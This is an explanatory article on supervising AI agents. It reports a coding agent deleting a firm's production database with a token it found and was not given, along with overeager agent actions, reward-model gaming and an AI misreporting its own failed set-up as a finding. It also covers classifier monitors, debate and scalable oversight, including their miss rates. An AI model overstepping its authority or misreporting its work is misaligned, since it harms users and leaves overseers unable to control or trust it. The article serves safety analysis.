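# Automating the Supervision of AI Agents, and the Case for Keeping People in It

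## What supervising an AI agent involves

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or moving data. Its output goes to other software that carries it out, whereas a chatbot's text goes to a person who decides what to do with it. Supervision means directing, approving, watching, reviewing, stopping and answering for what an agent does. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. Agents now act faster and for longer than most people can follow, and developers have started giving parts of the supervision to other AI systems.

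### The PocketOS incident

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to keep their reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one that its customers were using. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

Crane was using Cursor, a popular coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.6, then the flagship model of the AI company Anthropic. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for tests, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion required a token, a kind of password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the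 token to manage web domains and did not know that it also permitted deletions. The agent sent Railway a single command, and nine seconds later the production data was gone, along with the backups in the same volume.

On Saturday morning people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, because the newest backup he could restore was three months old. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Railway had recovered the data by Monday.

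When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but it probably deserves less weight than that. A language model writes such an explanation after the event, in reply to a pointed question, and a fluent account of a mistake may not describe what led to it, so the command and its effects are better evidence.

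### Six supervisory tasks

Supervising an agent involves six tasks: setting the goal and limits, approving individual actions, watching the run, reviewing it afterwards, stopping the agent and repairing any damage, and answering for the result. Each of them could have changed what happened to PocketOS, though people would have had to do some of them long before that Friday.

Crane's goal was harmless. The problem was the limits on the agent, some of which existed only as written instructions. The rule the agent quoted back to him forbade destructive "git" commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule did not literally cover deleting a cloud volume, though that was hardly outside its purpose. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the real limits must be built into the systems an agent acts on.

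The token should have been such a limit. Crane says that Railway offered no way to narrow one. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the company's set-up process did not make the choice obvious. They are partly talking about different kinds of limits. The ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists can be limited to one project or environment, but Crane also wanted to limit what a token could do. A token for managing customers' domains may well have needed access to production anyway, in which case only a limit on what it could do would have saved the data. If the token could only change domains, the command would have failed whatever the model did.

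Approval is the task most people think of first. Railway's interface for programs required no confirmation. Cursor has a mode that limits an agent to reading until the user approves its plan, but Crane did not say whether he had it on. If he had seen the command beforehand, he would have read the word "volumeDelete" followed by a string of letters and digits. The word should have been enough to stop an attentive person, since he had not asked for any deletion, but he would have had to look up the string to learn whether the volume belonged to staging or production. Crane now wants every destructive operation to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone. His examples include a text message, an email and typing the volume's name, though the last looks weak because an agent can also type a name.

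Crane told Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, that he was at his computer during the nine seconds and realised something was wrong when texts began to arrive about systems going down. His watching made no difference, but there was an earlier warning sign when the agent searched unrelated files for a token. That is odd behaviour for a routine job, and a watcher who knew to look for it could have stepped in before there was any damage. Damage can also happen more slowly. In September 2026 another coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'*, and a person at the screen could have saved some of them.

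Reviewing an action afterwards comes too late to stop it, but may help prevent the next one. Another Railway customer had lost a volume around 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that a deletion through the website could be undone for 48 hours, while a deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. So the company already knew about the gap, but closed it only after Crane's post had drawn millions of views. PocketOS might also have found the weaknesses in its own setup by auditing its stored tokens and where its backups were kept.

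The same gap shows how much depends on being able to stop an agent and repair the damage. Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, whichever way the command arrives. Under that rule, the agent's mistake would have caused Crane only a few hours of trouble. A stop button in Cursor would not have helped once the command was sent, because the deletion ran on Railway's machines. This case illustrates the warning by Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. For most of the outage, Crane was waiting to hear whether anyone could restore it.

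The remaining part of supervision is answering for the result, which nobody was eager to do. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and contacted lawyers. Cooper spoke of a "rogue customer AI" that held a token with full permissions. *Vibe coding killed PocketOS's database, not the AI* (Boran, 2026) quotes a widely shared reply to Crane's post that called the affair "100% this guy's fault". Several days later, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). The agent had apologised, but it could not compensate anyone or lose a job over it.

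Zhu and Cai distinguish the delegator, who sets the goal and grants the authority, from the operator, who approves, monitors or takes over, and both from the people whom the action affects. Crane was both delegator and operator. The rental firms and their customers had delegated nothing and could stop nothing, and somebody owed them an explanation. Answering for a loss does not undo it, but expecting to answer for one can prevent it if people take more care as a result. In the debate on autonomous weapons, this kind of link between a machine's acts and a person who answers for them has become part of what is called meaningful human control.

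### Where the person stands, and how supervisors go wrong

Crane told Leib that every existing tool assumes a human in the loop, and asked "what happens when there's not a human in the loop?" People use the phrase loosely, but in its strict sense it means that an action waits until a person approves it. For example, Cursor displays the delete command and does nothing until Crane clicks yes. With a human on the loop, the agent acts unless a person watching it steps in, as when the commands scroll past and Crane can press stop. If that person is asleep, the agent keeps acting, whereas an agent that needs approval waits.

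Any supervisor, human or machine, can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. A supervisor that lets 2 of the 10 through has a miss rate of 20 per cent. If it also blocks 99 of the 990 harmless ones, its false-alarm rate is 10 per cent.

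The two figures have to be read together, because a supervisor could avoid every miss by blocking everything, or every false alarm by approving everything. When dangerous actions are rare, even a supervisor that is usually right can block mostly harmless ones. In this example the supervisor judges 90 per cent of harmless actions correctly, but only 8 of the 107 actions it blocks are dangerous. Someone who has to deal with all 107 will learn to expect blocked actions to be harmless. This is one cause of approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many mostly harmless requests gradually pay less attention.

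Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Unlike fatigue, which makes approvers stop reading, it can affect someone who reads every word, and it can occur at the very first request. For example, an agent reports that a volume belongs to staging, and the engineer approves the deletion without looking the volume up.

### Control and oversight

Laws and company policies often require "human oversight" without specifying which of these tasks it covers. To clarify this, Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, divide supervision into control and oversight. Control happens before or during an action, is part of running the system, and aims to prevent failure. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, remedy them, or give people reasons to avoid the next one. Oversight that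 is meant to prevent failures depends on control, because an alarm can't prevent an accident if nobody can stop the machine.

Under this scheme, narrow tokens and approval requests are forms of control, and reviewing logs afterwards is oversight. Manheim and Homewood class watching as active oversight, which becomes control when the watcher intervenes. They count liability for harm as oversight, but regard full accountability as something further, which oversight can support but not guarantee. They also acknowledge that the classification depends on where one draws the edge of the system. A factory inspector who rejects bad parts exercises control if the inspector and the production line form one system, but provides oversight if they form two. Railway's 48-hour delay is similarly ambiguous, because it repairs a deletion that someone has already ordered and also prevents the destruction of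 the data.

The conditions that Manheim and Homewood attach to these labels are perhaps more useful than the labels themselves. Control by a person fails when harm arrives faster than the person can understand and react, as it did in Crane's nine seconds. It also fails when the person is there only to approve a decision the system has effectively made, so saying that a human is in the loop proves very little. The supervisor must also be able to recognise a failure. They go further and argue that real-time oversight of code written by language models is not meaningful, because even the developers of a complex program often cannot tell what a change will do. That argument seems right for a subtle edit to a large program but is less convincing for a command with "delete" in its name.

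When nothing better is available, they suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation as a crude measure of supervision. A hypothetical supervisor might see half of an agent's actions, recognise 80 per cent of the failures among them and be able to fix 90 per cent of those it recognises. The product is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.36, so the supervisor catches and fixes roughly a third of failures. If any factor is zero, the product is zero. For example, if nobody sees a delete command before it runs, it doesn't matter how well they would have judged it.

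### Two questions about handing supervision over

Researchers can, at least in principle, test whether an AI does each of the six tasks as well as a person by comparing miss rates, false-alarm rates, reaction times, or the number of faults each finds in a log. An AI may match people on some tasks and not on others. It is also unclear what a test of answering for the result would measure, since that takes more than writing a good apology.

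Whether a person should do a task even if an AI does it better is a question about value. Suppose the tenants of a block of flats elect a committee to divide up the repair money. An AI system takes over the job, and after a year more roofs are sound and fewer tenants complain. One tenant might still want the committee back because she helped to choose it, can demand reasons for its decisions and can vote it out. Her neighbour, whose ceiling is dry for the first time in years, might think this absurd. They agree that the roofs have improved, so more data about the roofs would not settle their disagreement.

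A firm may also sensibly give an AI a task that it does somewhat worse than a careful person would, if the AI can check every action at once at almost no cost and the person would check only a few.

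## Replacing human approval with a classifier: Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic made roughly this trade with Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code used to wait for a person's approval before most commands and file changes. In August 2026 Anthropic handed most of these approvals to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each proposed action, in an arrangement it calls auto mode. It has published error rates for the classifier and for human approvers, so the two can be compared on this one supervisory task.

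### What people did with the prompts

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but needed the user's approval to write files, run commands or use the network. This rule seemed workable because most users were programmers who could judge a command. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, approval fatigue appeared within weeks, and users approved about 93 per cent of the prompts.

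Many users also turned off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run unasked. Many of these rules allowed every command that begins with "python", which is close to having no check, since a Python program can delete files or send them anywhere. Experienced users had moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. They let the agent act without asking about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted it more often.

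Anthropic first tried a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a command can reach. This cut the number of approval prompts by 84 per cent. But as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) points out, users have to configure a sandbox for each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. For much of the work, users therefore still had to choose between approving prompts constantly and having no check.

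### From research preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for customers on the Team plan. Its launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), presented the feature as a middle path between constant approval prompts and no prompts, and recommended using it in isolated environments. Auto mode became available to all users on 10 July. Hall's *PSA* (2026) reported that it became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. A feature that Anthropic had recommended for isolated environments thus became the normal setting on people's own machines in under five months.

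Auto mode has since become the default more widely. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked on 12 November, lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Unattended runs still start in manual mode, as do sessions at organisations that use the configuration for American health-privacy law. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's Chrome extension, for example, now offers automatic approval alongside manual approval and a mode that skips approvals.

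### How auto mode decides

If a user asks Claude Code to repair a failing test, the agent will read some files, edit a few, install a package, run the test and perhaps send the result to a shared server. Claude Code first compares each action with the user's rules, which can allow it, forbid it or require a prompt. When auto mode starts, it sets aside any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as the "python" rules, because these would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

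If no rule decides whether an action is allowed, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without further checks, except for a few protected files. Reading changes nothing, and the user can inspect and undo edits later through version control. Nobody approves most of the agent's code as it is written, so a person who cares about the code has to review it afterwards. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, network requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

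The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it does not flag the action, the action runs. If it does, the model gets the same material again and reasons before deciding. The first stage is fast, uses little compute and settles most actions, so the model only has to reason about the rest.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's proposed actions and, if the project has one, a file of standing instructions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for instance by asserting that the user had already agreed. It also removes the contents of files, web pages and command outputs, where an outsider could have planted instructions. A separate filter screens those before the agent reads them. The classifier therefore has less information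 than the agent. If the agent proposes to cancel job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Anthropic tried including the removed material, and the classifier did worse. When Anthropic supplied only the actions, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

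Much therefore depends on what counts as the user's consent. Under Anthropic's instructions, "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of branches (parallel versions of the code), and "can we fix this?" is a question, not an order. To lift a block, the user must name the action and whatever makes it dangerous. According to Anthropic's current documentation, "you can force-push" is too vague, because a force-push overwrites a branch's history and the user has not said which branch. A user can also forbid an action in conversation, for example by writing "don't push". But Claude Code does not store this as a rule, and the prohibition can disappear when the program shortens a long conversation to save space.

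When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the job. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval. Unattended runs have no one to ask. In March, they ended when they reached either limit, but now the agent continues without running the blocked action.

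These rules would probably have saved PocketOS's data had they applied, but Crane's agent was running in Cursor, which does not have auto mode. A month before the deletion, Anthropic described an incident from its own log in which an agent met a login error and began searching files for other tokens, and it listed this among the things auto mode should block. Auto mode now lets plain file reads through unchecked, so Crane's agent might still have found the token, but the delete command would have gone to the classifier. By default, the classifier blocks the deletion of stored data that the agent did not create and the user did not name. That rule would have applied whether the volume belonged to staging or production.

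### The first error rates

For the March release, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The false-alarm rate was 0.4 per cent, or about 40 actions. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent, or about 850. A false alarm is also less disruptive than it would be with a human approver, because the agent usually finds another way without interrupting anyone.

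A low false-alarm rate can still produce a noticeable number of blocks. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10 per cent of sessions have included a block. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the evidence is weak, because a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent would produce that many blocks in sessions of about 26 actions each, even if no agent ever attempted anything dangerous.

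The miss rate was much worse. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases of what it calls overeager actions, in which Claude was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The classifier let 17 per cent of them through, or about nine. The first stage had missed only 6.6 per cent. The second stage removed most of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses.

The 17 per cent that Anthropic calls "the honest number" is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases. If nine of them got through, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 per cent, and that interval accounts only for chance. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch. Anthropic also used the set to tune the classifier and choose between designs, which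 tends to make the chosen design look better than it is.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes for others to review), and the agent decides to force-push. The classifier accepts the request as permission, although the user said nothing about overwriting history. In other cases the user had approved something similar earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as still in force. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A new human assistant told to "sort out my diary" also has to guess whether that includes cancelling the dentist, but can ask.

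OpenAI made a similar change in April 2026 with Auto-review, a mode of its coding agent Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, and a second agent reviews only the actions that would cross its boundary. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7, after which Codex found a safer route in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. They estimate that Codex now stops for a person about 200 times less often. The reviewer caught 90.3 per cent of overeager actions, but the test cases were invented, so the figure does not show that it is better than Anthropic's classifier. The reviewer also sees the agent's visible messages and the outputs of its commands, both of which Anthropic withholds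 from its classifier. It can therefore check where a job number came from, but the agent has more chance to mislead it. The reviewer interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Trębacz and her colleagues warn that the system guarantees nothing and does not defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

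The March figures did not measure how well people reviewed permission prompts, so Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. They answered Claude Code's permission prompts while working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

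People blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89.0 per cent. Anthropic reports 800 commands that only the classifier blocked and 6 that only the person blocked. By subtraction, both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
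| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring human approval as well as the classifier's would have blocked only six more commands than the classifier alone. If a command had run only when both the person and the classifier allowed it, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the classifier alone.

One reason is that people tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. If their errors had been independent, we would expect people to have caught 13.6 per cent of the classifier's 116 misses, or about 16. They caught 6, and a shortfall that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such studies. However, Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, so one or two innocent-looking commands could account for the overlap. Two AI systems can also make the same errors, which matters when one supervises the other.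 Here the overlap made little practical difference, because people caught only about one dangerous command in seven. Even if they had caught 16 of the classifier's misses, people and the classifier together would have caught only 90.5 per cent of the dangerous commands.

The study also measured approval fatigue. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue can't fully explain the testers' low rate, however, because they approved roughly five in six dangerous commands even at the beginning. Perhaps they were already in the habit of clicking yes. They also had no stake in the code. An engineer whose own customers' bookings were at risk might read a delete command more carefully, but the study doesn't show how much more carefully.

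The classifier had an advantage as well. Because the experimenters inserted each dangerous command, the tester had probably typed nothing that resembled permission for it. In March, the classifier's usual mistake was misreading permission, so the study may have tested it on dangerous commands that were easier to catch. Anthropic also reported no false-alarm rate for either side, so the comparison covers only how many dangerous commands each caught. Still, a gap of 75 percentage points is very large. Even if more motivated people caught three times as many commands as these testers, they would catch fewer than half.

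### Plans and single commands

Users of Claude Code reject only 3 per cent of single permission prompts, but they reject 39 per cent of plans for a whole job. Anthropic reads the first figure as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but an approval rate proves little by itself. If 97 per cent of prompts are harmless and wanted, users should approve 97 per cent of them. OpenAI's reviewer approves 99.1 per cent of what reaches it, and nobody attributes that to fatigue. The study of testers is better evidence of reflexive clicking because the experimenters knew which command was dangerous.

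The contrast between the two rates is more informative. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and the user knows better than anyone whether they want that. A permission prompt shows a single command, which is often hard to read, and is one of dozens that interrupt the user's other work. Someone who barely glances at the fortieth command may well notice that a plan includes rewriting the payment system when they asked for a new button.

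But rejecting a plan doesn't always prevent an accident. People also reject plans because they prefer another design or have changed their minds, and some users choose to work from plans because they like to review things. No one has replaced one step of a plan with a dangerous one and counted how many users noticed. The 39 per cent suggests that people engage with plans, which they would have to do to catch a problem.

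Human input is also most useful to the classifier in setting the goal and its limits. The classifier often recognises a dangerous action but fails to work out whether the user agreed to it. An approved plan that says "overwrite the history of my test branch, and leave the main branch alone" is much better evidence of consent than the request "clean up the PR". For this combination, at least, there is good reason to expect the person and the classifier to do better together, because the person supplies information the classifier lacks.

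### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained harm at least that severe that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of flagged auto mode sessions. There was a gap at every level of severity.

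These were real projects that their owners had good reason to care about, so the comparison fills an important gap left by the study of testers. But its percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and this could bias the result. Suppose that each mode produced 63 seriously harmful sessions in the same amount of use, and that the safety systems flagged all of them. If those systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total but 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer and contain more to flag, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent. Auto mode would look more than twice as safe when it was no safer. The bias could equally run the other way and hide part of a real advantage. Anthropic does not give the session counts needed to tell which is the case.

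The users had also chosen their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. People who work on live databases may have been more likely to keep manual approval, and they had more opportunity to damage one. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it can't show how much of the difference the classifier caused.

### The reviews that Anthropic still leaves to people

All these comparisons come from Anthropic, which sells the product and benefits when agents run for longer without interruption. It advertises in its announcement that business users who adopt auto mode complete about 25 per cent more pull requests. Anthropic did have two outside organisations run adversarial tests, and auto mode did well in them, although in one the classifier still missed 7 per cent of the attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it. Someone else could fairly easily repeat the study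 of 1,053 testers, preferably with programmers working on their own code and with harmless but odd-looking commands mixed in to measure false alarms.

The evidence also doesn't cover all the products where Anthropic now uses auto mode. The announcement says that Anthropic's figures on people and on harm are for Claude Code only, but the October change covers apps whose users may never have written a program. Those users are probably even worse than programmers at judging a shell command, which favours the classifier. However, much of what an agent does for them doesn't involve shell commands, and they can't undo a tactless email to a client the way a programmer can undo a bad edit with version control.

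Anthropic's claims are more modest than the headline figures. In March it wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. In August it said that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it had tested, but it was comparing auto mode with the average user clicking through prompts. These statements are compatible because a careful approver supervises very differently from an average one. Most people would consider themselves careful approvers, but few of the 1,053 testers were.

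Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though it has reported that people miss 86 per cent of dangerous commands. The advice makes more sense if reviews are rare and the reviewer has time for them. A user can write a rule that makes Claude Code ask before, say, every change to the live database, and leave the rest to the classifier. That person might see two prompts a day instead of a hundred, and would know that each concerned something important. Anthropic has not measured whether they would then catch many more dangerous commands than the 17 per cent that testers caught early in a session.

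## AI systems that supervise other AI systems

When Claude Code's classifier blocks a command, one AI model is supervising another. *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates* (Tallinn and Ngo, 2022) proposed this kind of arrangement for much more capable systems, four years before auto mode became the default. Jaan Tallinn is an engineer who helped build Skype and now funds research on AI risk, and Richard Ngo is an AI researcher. They wrote when GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was still impressive, so their technical claims are now mostly of historical interest, but their account of why people would need help with supervision has lasted better.

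### Tallinn and Ngo's proposal

Tallinn and Ngo suggested building AI systems as delegates, which fall between tools and fully autonomous systems. A tool does specific tasks through a fixed interface, which is too rigid for an AI that can do most things. A fully autonomous system pursues its own goals for as long as it runs. A delegate decides for itself how to do a job but has no lasting goals outside it. If you ask a delegate to book a flight, it can choose the airline, but it shouldn't move your holiday to June because it expects you to enjoy June more. Because developers can't foresee every way a delegate might overstep, Tallinn and Ngo wanted users to keep evaluating its behaviour after release, and developers to train later systems on those evaluations.

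Human evaluation will probably fall short as AI improves, however many users take part. The better an AI is at a task, the harder it is for a person to tell whether it has done it well. Experts in chess and Go already struggle to distinguish a machine's blunders from its brilliant moves, and the consequences of a business decision are harder to trace than those of a chess move. An AI may also act faster, and produce more data, than anyone can follow. Training an AI on human approval also rewards work that only looks good. In one early experiment, a person rewarded a simulated robot for grasping a ball, and the robot learned to look as if it had grasped it. Evaluators can penalise the tricks they notice, but the training still rewards those they miss.

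They saw two ways for AI to help with supervision. The first is a supervision tool, which extends the judgement of a person who remains the supervisor. For example, a reward model learns to imitate people's evaluations and can then score far more behaviour than people could, including the billions of steps in some training runs. Such tools need continual attention. When people stopped supplying new evaluations, agents eventually found undesirable behaviour that the reward model scored highly. The second is recursive supervision, in which a person hands the supervision to an AI, which a third AI may supervise in turn. Claude Code's classifier is a modest example, since it decides without a person but can only allow or block actions.

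Their main example of recursive supervision was debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposite conclusions, and a person decides which made the better case. Suppose they debate whether a 40,000-line change to a payroll program is safe. A person can't review all of it, but if one debater points to a line that pays everyone twice in a leap year, the person can check that line. Only one debater can win, so in theory each learns to make arguments the other can't rebut. False arguments are therefore risky, because the opponent may expose them.

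Tallinn and Ngo identified two bottlenecks in debate. The opponent has to find the flaw, and the judge has to recognise it as a flaw. They mentioned cross-examination and real-world tests of the debaters' claims as ways to make judging easier, but said much work remained. Recursive supervision was still speculative in 2022. Companies now sell it, and researchers have begun to measure how well debate and other forms of it work.

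### Where the chain of supervisors ends

Tallinn and Ngo define recursive supervision as one AI delegate supervising another, "which might then supervise another AI delegate, which. . .". An obvious objection is that people want an agent supervised because they can't simply trust it, and they can't simply trust an AI supervisor either. That supervisor then needs its own supervisor, and so does the next one. The chain must go on for ever, loop back on itself, or end with something that people have good reason to trust without further supervision.

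This regress argument is weaker than it looks because some links in the chain are easier to trust than others. Claude Code's classifier, for example, can wrongly allow a deletion, but it can't delete anything itself. Anthropic can also test it on commands already known to be dangerous, which is much easier than anticipating everything a coding agent might do. The chain can therefore become easier to check as it gets longer, but it still has to end somewhere. It could end with a person, a group of systems that check one another, or a proof that a computer can check.

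### A person at the top

The person at the end of a chain of supervisors doesn't have to approve every action. Suppose an AI supervisor allows 1,000 of an agent's actions each day, and two of them are dangerous. A person who checks 20 of the 1,000 at random has about a 4 per cent chance of seeing a dangerous one each day, so she will prevent very little. But over 100 days she has about a 98 per cent chance of seeing at least one. On average she will find four in the 2,000 actions she checks, which gives her a rough idea of how often the supervisor allows a dangerous action. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, she provides oversight and leaves control to the AI supervisor.

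Human review only works if the reviewer actually looks at the action and can recognise a dangerous one. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) warns that automation bias can lead reviewers to approve the AI's verdicts without checking them. Showing the reviewer the action before the AI's verdict would be a sensible precaution. Testing the AI supervisor in advance also helps, but models increasingly suspect when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence.

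Tallinn and Ngo worried about the harder case, in which the system at the bottom of the chain is more capable than the person at the top. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) treats this kind of supervision as a game between a weaker supervisor and a stronger opponent. Each player gets an Elo rating, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should score about 10 points out of every 11. A model's supervision rating rises with its general ability, except below a certain level, where it can't do the task at all, and above a higher level, where extra ability makes no difference.

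Engels and his colleagues then studied chains of supervision, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted supervisor of a still stronger one, and so on. Small steps are easier than large ones, but each step is another chance to fail. If five steps each succeed 90 per cent of the time, all five succeed only 59 per cent of the time. The researchers calculated how many steps give the whole chain the best chance of success for a given gap in ability.

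They applied the theory to four games with a gap of 400 points. The chain succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia (a party game about identifying hidden opponents), 10.0 per cent in a search for backdoors in code, and 9.4 per cent in a war game. The rates were lower still against stronger opponents. Debate did best, which is encouraging for Tallinn and Ngo's choice of example. But some of its lead may come from the rules of the game, since a judge who tossed a coin between two debaters would be right half the time. A supervisor that fails about half the time is also too unreliable to protect a production database. A developer who kept the gap well below 400 points could presumably do better.

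Another approach is to have AI do the research on supervision. Anthropic tried this in an experiment it announced in April 2026, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The problem was how to train a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher, which stands in for people training an AI that surpasses them. The student was a small open model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the teacher had half a billion. The measure of success was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered, where 0 means it did no better than its teacher and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. For example, if the teacher scores 60 and a student trained on correct answers would score 80, a student that scores 70 has recovered half the gap, or 0.5.

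Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising existing methods and reached 0.23. Anthropic reports that a team of Claude agents reached 0.97 after five further days and 800 hours of combined work. In the example above, those results would correspond to scores of about 65 and 79. The agents worked roughly seven times as many hours as the researchers, who would have put in about 112 hours between them at eight hours a day. But the agents cost about $22 an hour, or $18,000 in total, so a laboratory can easily afford the extra time.

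The agents could make such progress partly because the researchers had the correct answers and could score every idea automatically, so nobody had to judge the agents' reasoning. In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks of deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and other failures, but acknowledged that measuring success in alignment research is extremely difficult. A person at the top of this chain of supervision has to choose a measure that remains valid after hundreds of hours of effort to raise the score.

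When there is no such score, someone has to read the work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave leading models tasks from its own staff's jobs and graded the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out. The model capped response length so low that 22 per cent of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A manager who read only the conclusion would have been misled, and would have had to check the set-up to find the mistake.

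### Supervisors that make the same mistakes

If a person can't check enough, a company might add a second AI supervisor. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same things. Suppose each has a miss rate of p. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss a given dangerous action is p × p. If their errors have a correlation of r, the joint miss rate is

p² + r·p(1 − p)

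The second term is the covariance of the two errors, or how much more often they occur together than they would if they were independent. With p at 10 per cent, the pair misses 1 per cent of dangerous actions when r is 0 and 5.5 per cent when r is 0.5. When r is 1, the pair misses 10 per cent, the same as one supervisor alone.

| Correlation r | Both miss, p = 10% | Both miss, p = 5% |
|---|---:|---:|
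| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 4.1% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

The table implies that supervisors with lower individual miss rates can let more dangerous actions through as a pair if their errors are more strongly correlated. Two that each miss 5 per cent, with a correlation of 0.8, let more through together than two that each miss 10 per cent with a correlation of 0.2. A worse second supervisor can therefore be the better choice. If the first misses 10 per cent, adding one that misses 30 per cent independently brings the joint miss rate down to 3 per cent, which is lower than the rate with a second 10 per cent supervisor whose errors correlate with the first's at 0.5.

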